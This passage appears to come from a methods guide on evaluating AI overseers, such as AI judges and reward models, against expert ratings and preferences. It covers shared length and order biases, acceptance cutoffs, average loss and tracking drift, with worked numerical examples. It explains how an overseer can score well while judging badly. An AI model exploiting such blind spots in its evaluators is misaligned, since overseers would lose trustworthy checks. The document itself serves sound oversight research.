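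Comparisons also used more computing. When both methods had the same number of model calls on the 232 papers, averaging five ratings per paper raised the correlation to 0.482, while comparisons reached 0.410. Neither method was good enough to make decisions alone, because rejecting every paper in the full set would have been right 59.5 percent of the time, and no method beat that.

In a second example, the study tested five scoring methods against reviewers' scores, the conference's decisions and later citations, and each reference ranked the methods differently. On the 126 papers used for the citation analysis, rating papers in groups of five correlated less with reviewers' scores than Elo did (0.242 versus 0.353), but it had the highest correlation with citations of any AI method (0.380). Reviewers' own scores correlated more strongly with citations (0.568). Citations are an imperfect measure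 of quality, and 126 papers from one conference are too few to establish that group ratings detect something reviewers miss.

### When experts and overseers share a bias

Every comparison so far assumes that closer agreement with the reference means better oversight. This assumption fails if the overseer and the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose the better memo is the longer one in half of all pairs. Experts prefer the better memo 90 percent of the time when it is longer but only 40 percent when it is shorter. Overseer S ignores length, and Overseer T favors longer memos. Apart from the effect of length, the overseers' mistakes are unrelated to the experts'.

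| | Overseer S | Overseer T |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better memo when it is longer | 80% | 95% |
| Picks the better memo when it is shorter | 80% | 35% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Agreement with one expert | 59% | 70% |
| Agreement with the majority of 17 experts | 56% | 77% |

T is the worse overseer, but it agrees with the experts more often. Using the majority vote of 17 experts doubles this lead in agreement, because the majority picks the longer memo even more consistently than a single expert does. When the better memo is the shorter one, the majority picks it only 20 percent of the time.

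Training can create this problem because a reward model trained on experts' preferences learns any bias in them, and other experts with the same bias will then give it a high score. Using the same format for training and testing may strengthen the effect if direct comparison makes both the experts and the overseer pay more attention to length.

Researchers can look for a shared bias by splitting the pairs according to which memo the experts chose. In this example, T agrees with one expert on 83 percent of the pairs where the expert chose the longer memo, but on only 29 percent where the expert chose the shorter one. S agrees on 56 and 68 percent, respectively. T's high agreement therefore depends on length, though the split does not show who is right. Researchers can also compare both overseers with a rule that always picks the longer memo, which here would agree with one expert 75 percent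 of the time, more often than either overseer.

Length may matter less for recent AI judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges and, with one pairwise prompt, found very little bias toward longer responses. Two judges in commercial use gave highly repeatable verdicts, but those verdicts depended strongly on the order of the responses. If an overseer and the experts see every pair in the same order, such a bias could also raise their agreement, so researchers should randomize the order separately for the overseer and the experts.

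### Four combinations of formats

The overseer and the experts can each give either ratings or preferences, and different combinations detect different mistakes.

| Overseer gives | Experts give | What researchers can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Ratings | Leniency, a compressed scale, wrong decisions to accept or reject, large errors in order | Differences too small for the scale; errors the experts share |
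| Ratings | Preferences | Whether the overseer's scores put outputs in the right order, including close pairs | Leniency and a badly placed acceptance threshold |
| Preferences | Ratings | Whether the overseer picks the higher-rated output, and how much quality its mistakes cost | Whether it would accept two bad outputs; its choices between equally rated outputs |
| Preferences | Preferences | Whether it makes the same choices as experts, including between close outputs | How good either output is, how costly a mistake is, and biases that comparison magnifies in both |

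When both the experts and the overseer give ratings, researchers can test the most kinds of decisions, but the results depend on how each uses the scale. They therefore still need anchors to correct for drift in the experts' standards.

When the overseer rates outputs but the experts don't, the overseer can score well and still be useless for approving work, as Overseer X was. If its rating scale is so coarse that both outputs in many pairs get the same rating, researchers can ask it to compare those outputs directly, as Landesberg did.

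When only the experts give ratings, researchers can calculate the average loss from the overseer's choices:

average loss = average of (highest expert rating − expert rating of the chosen output).

Suppose two overseers each make one mistake in ten choices. One picks a memo rated 5 over a memo rated 6, and the other picks a memo rated 2 over a memo rated 6. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 90 percent, but their average losses are 0.1 and 0.4 points. Expert preferences that don't record strength would not show this difference.

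When experts and overseers both give preferences, researchers avoid differences in how people use a scale and can test close pairs directly. But Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should include some pairs in which the worse output looks better. They could also have a few experts judge each output alone before comparing the two. If the experts' choices then change and a different overseer scores higher, the original result depended on seeing the outputs together.

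Researchers comparing two overseers should normally have both judge in the same format. If one gives ratings and the other gives preferences, a difference in their scores may come from the format. An exception is when each overseer will use its own format in practice, because the format is then part of what the researchers are testing.

### Matching the reference to the task

An overseer that chooses among candidates needs a reference that covers several outputs for the same task. Expert preferences work well here when the candidates are close in quality. The test should use as many candidates as the overseer will face in practice, since a larger set gives the overseer more chances to choose a bad output. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason to have experts rate the chosen outputs as well. If experts prefer one overseer's choices but don't rate them higher, the improvement may be small,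 or people may notice it only when they compare outputs.

When an overseer decides whether to accept work, experts need to make the same decision, either by rating each output against a defined threshold or by saying whether they would use it. Experts should also have the option to answer that either decision is reasonable. Researchers should set the overseer's cutoff on one group of outputs and test it on another. They should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs separately, because an overseer that rejects everything can still have fairly high overall accuracy.

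The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a strict cutoff lets through 2 bad memos and rejects 30 good ones, while a looser cutoff lets through 6 bad memos and rejects 10 good ones. If a bad memo does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, the strict cutoff is better, because its mistakes do as much harm as 50 needless rejections, compared with 70 for the looser one. If a bad memo does only twice as much harm, the totals are 34 and 22, and the looser cutoff is better. Preferences between memos would not provide the counts needed for this calculation.

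Tracking quality over time requires a fixed standard of comparison. A system's win rate against its current rivals can fall while its work improves, because the rivals improve faster. Its ratings can also fall because experts expect more. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping a set of old outputs and having experts compare them with new ones, in random order and without being told which is which. These comparisons show whether the new work is better, but only current ratings can show whether it meets today's standards.

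The overseer needs a fixed test set too. In Huang and Zhou's study, agreement between the comparison method and reviewers fell from a kappa of 0.267 on the 232 papers to 0.076 on all 11,513, with the same model and cutoff. The smaller set deliberately included many very good and very bad papers, while most papers in the full set were close to the cutoff. An overseer's agreement with experts could similarly fall if AI outputs became more alike, even if its judgment had not changed. Testing it again on the original outputs would show whether the overseer had become worse or its task harder.
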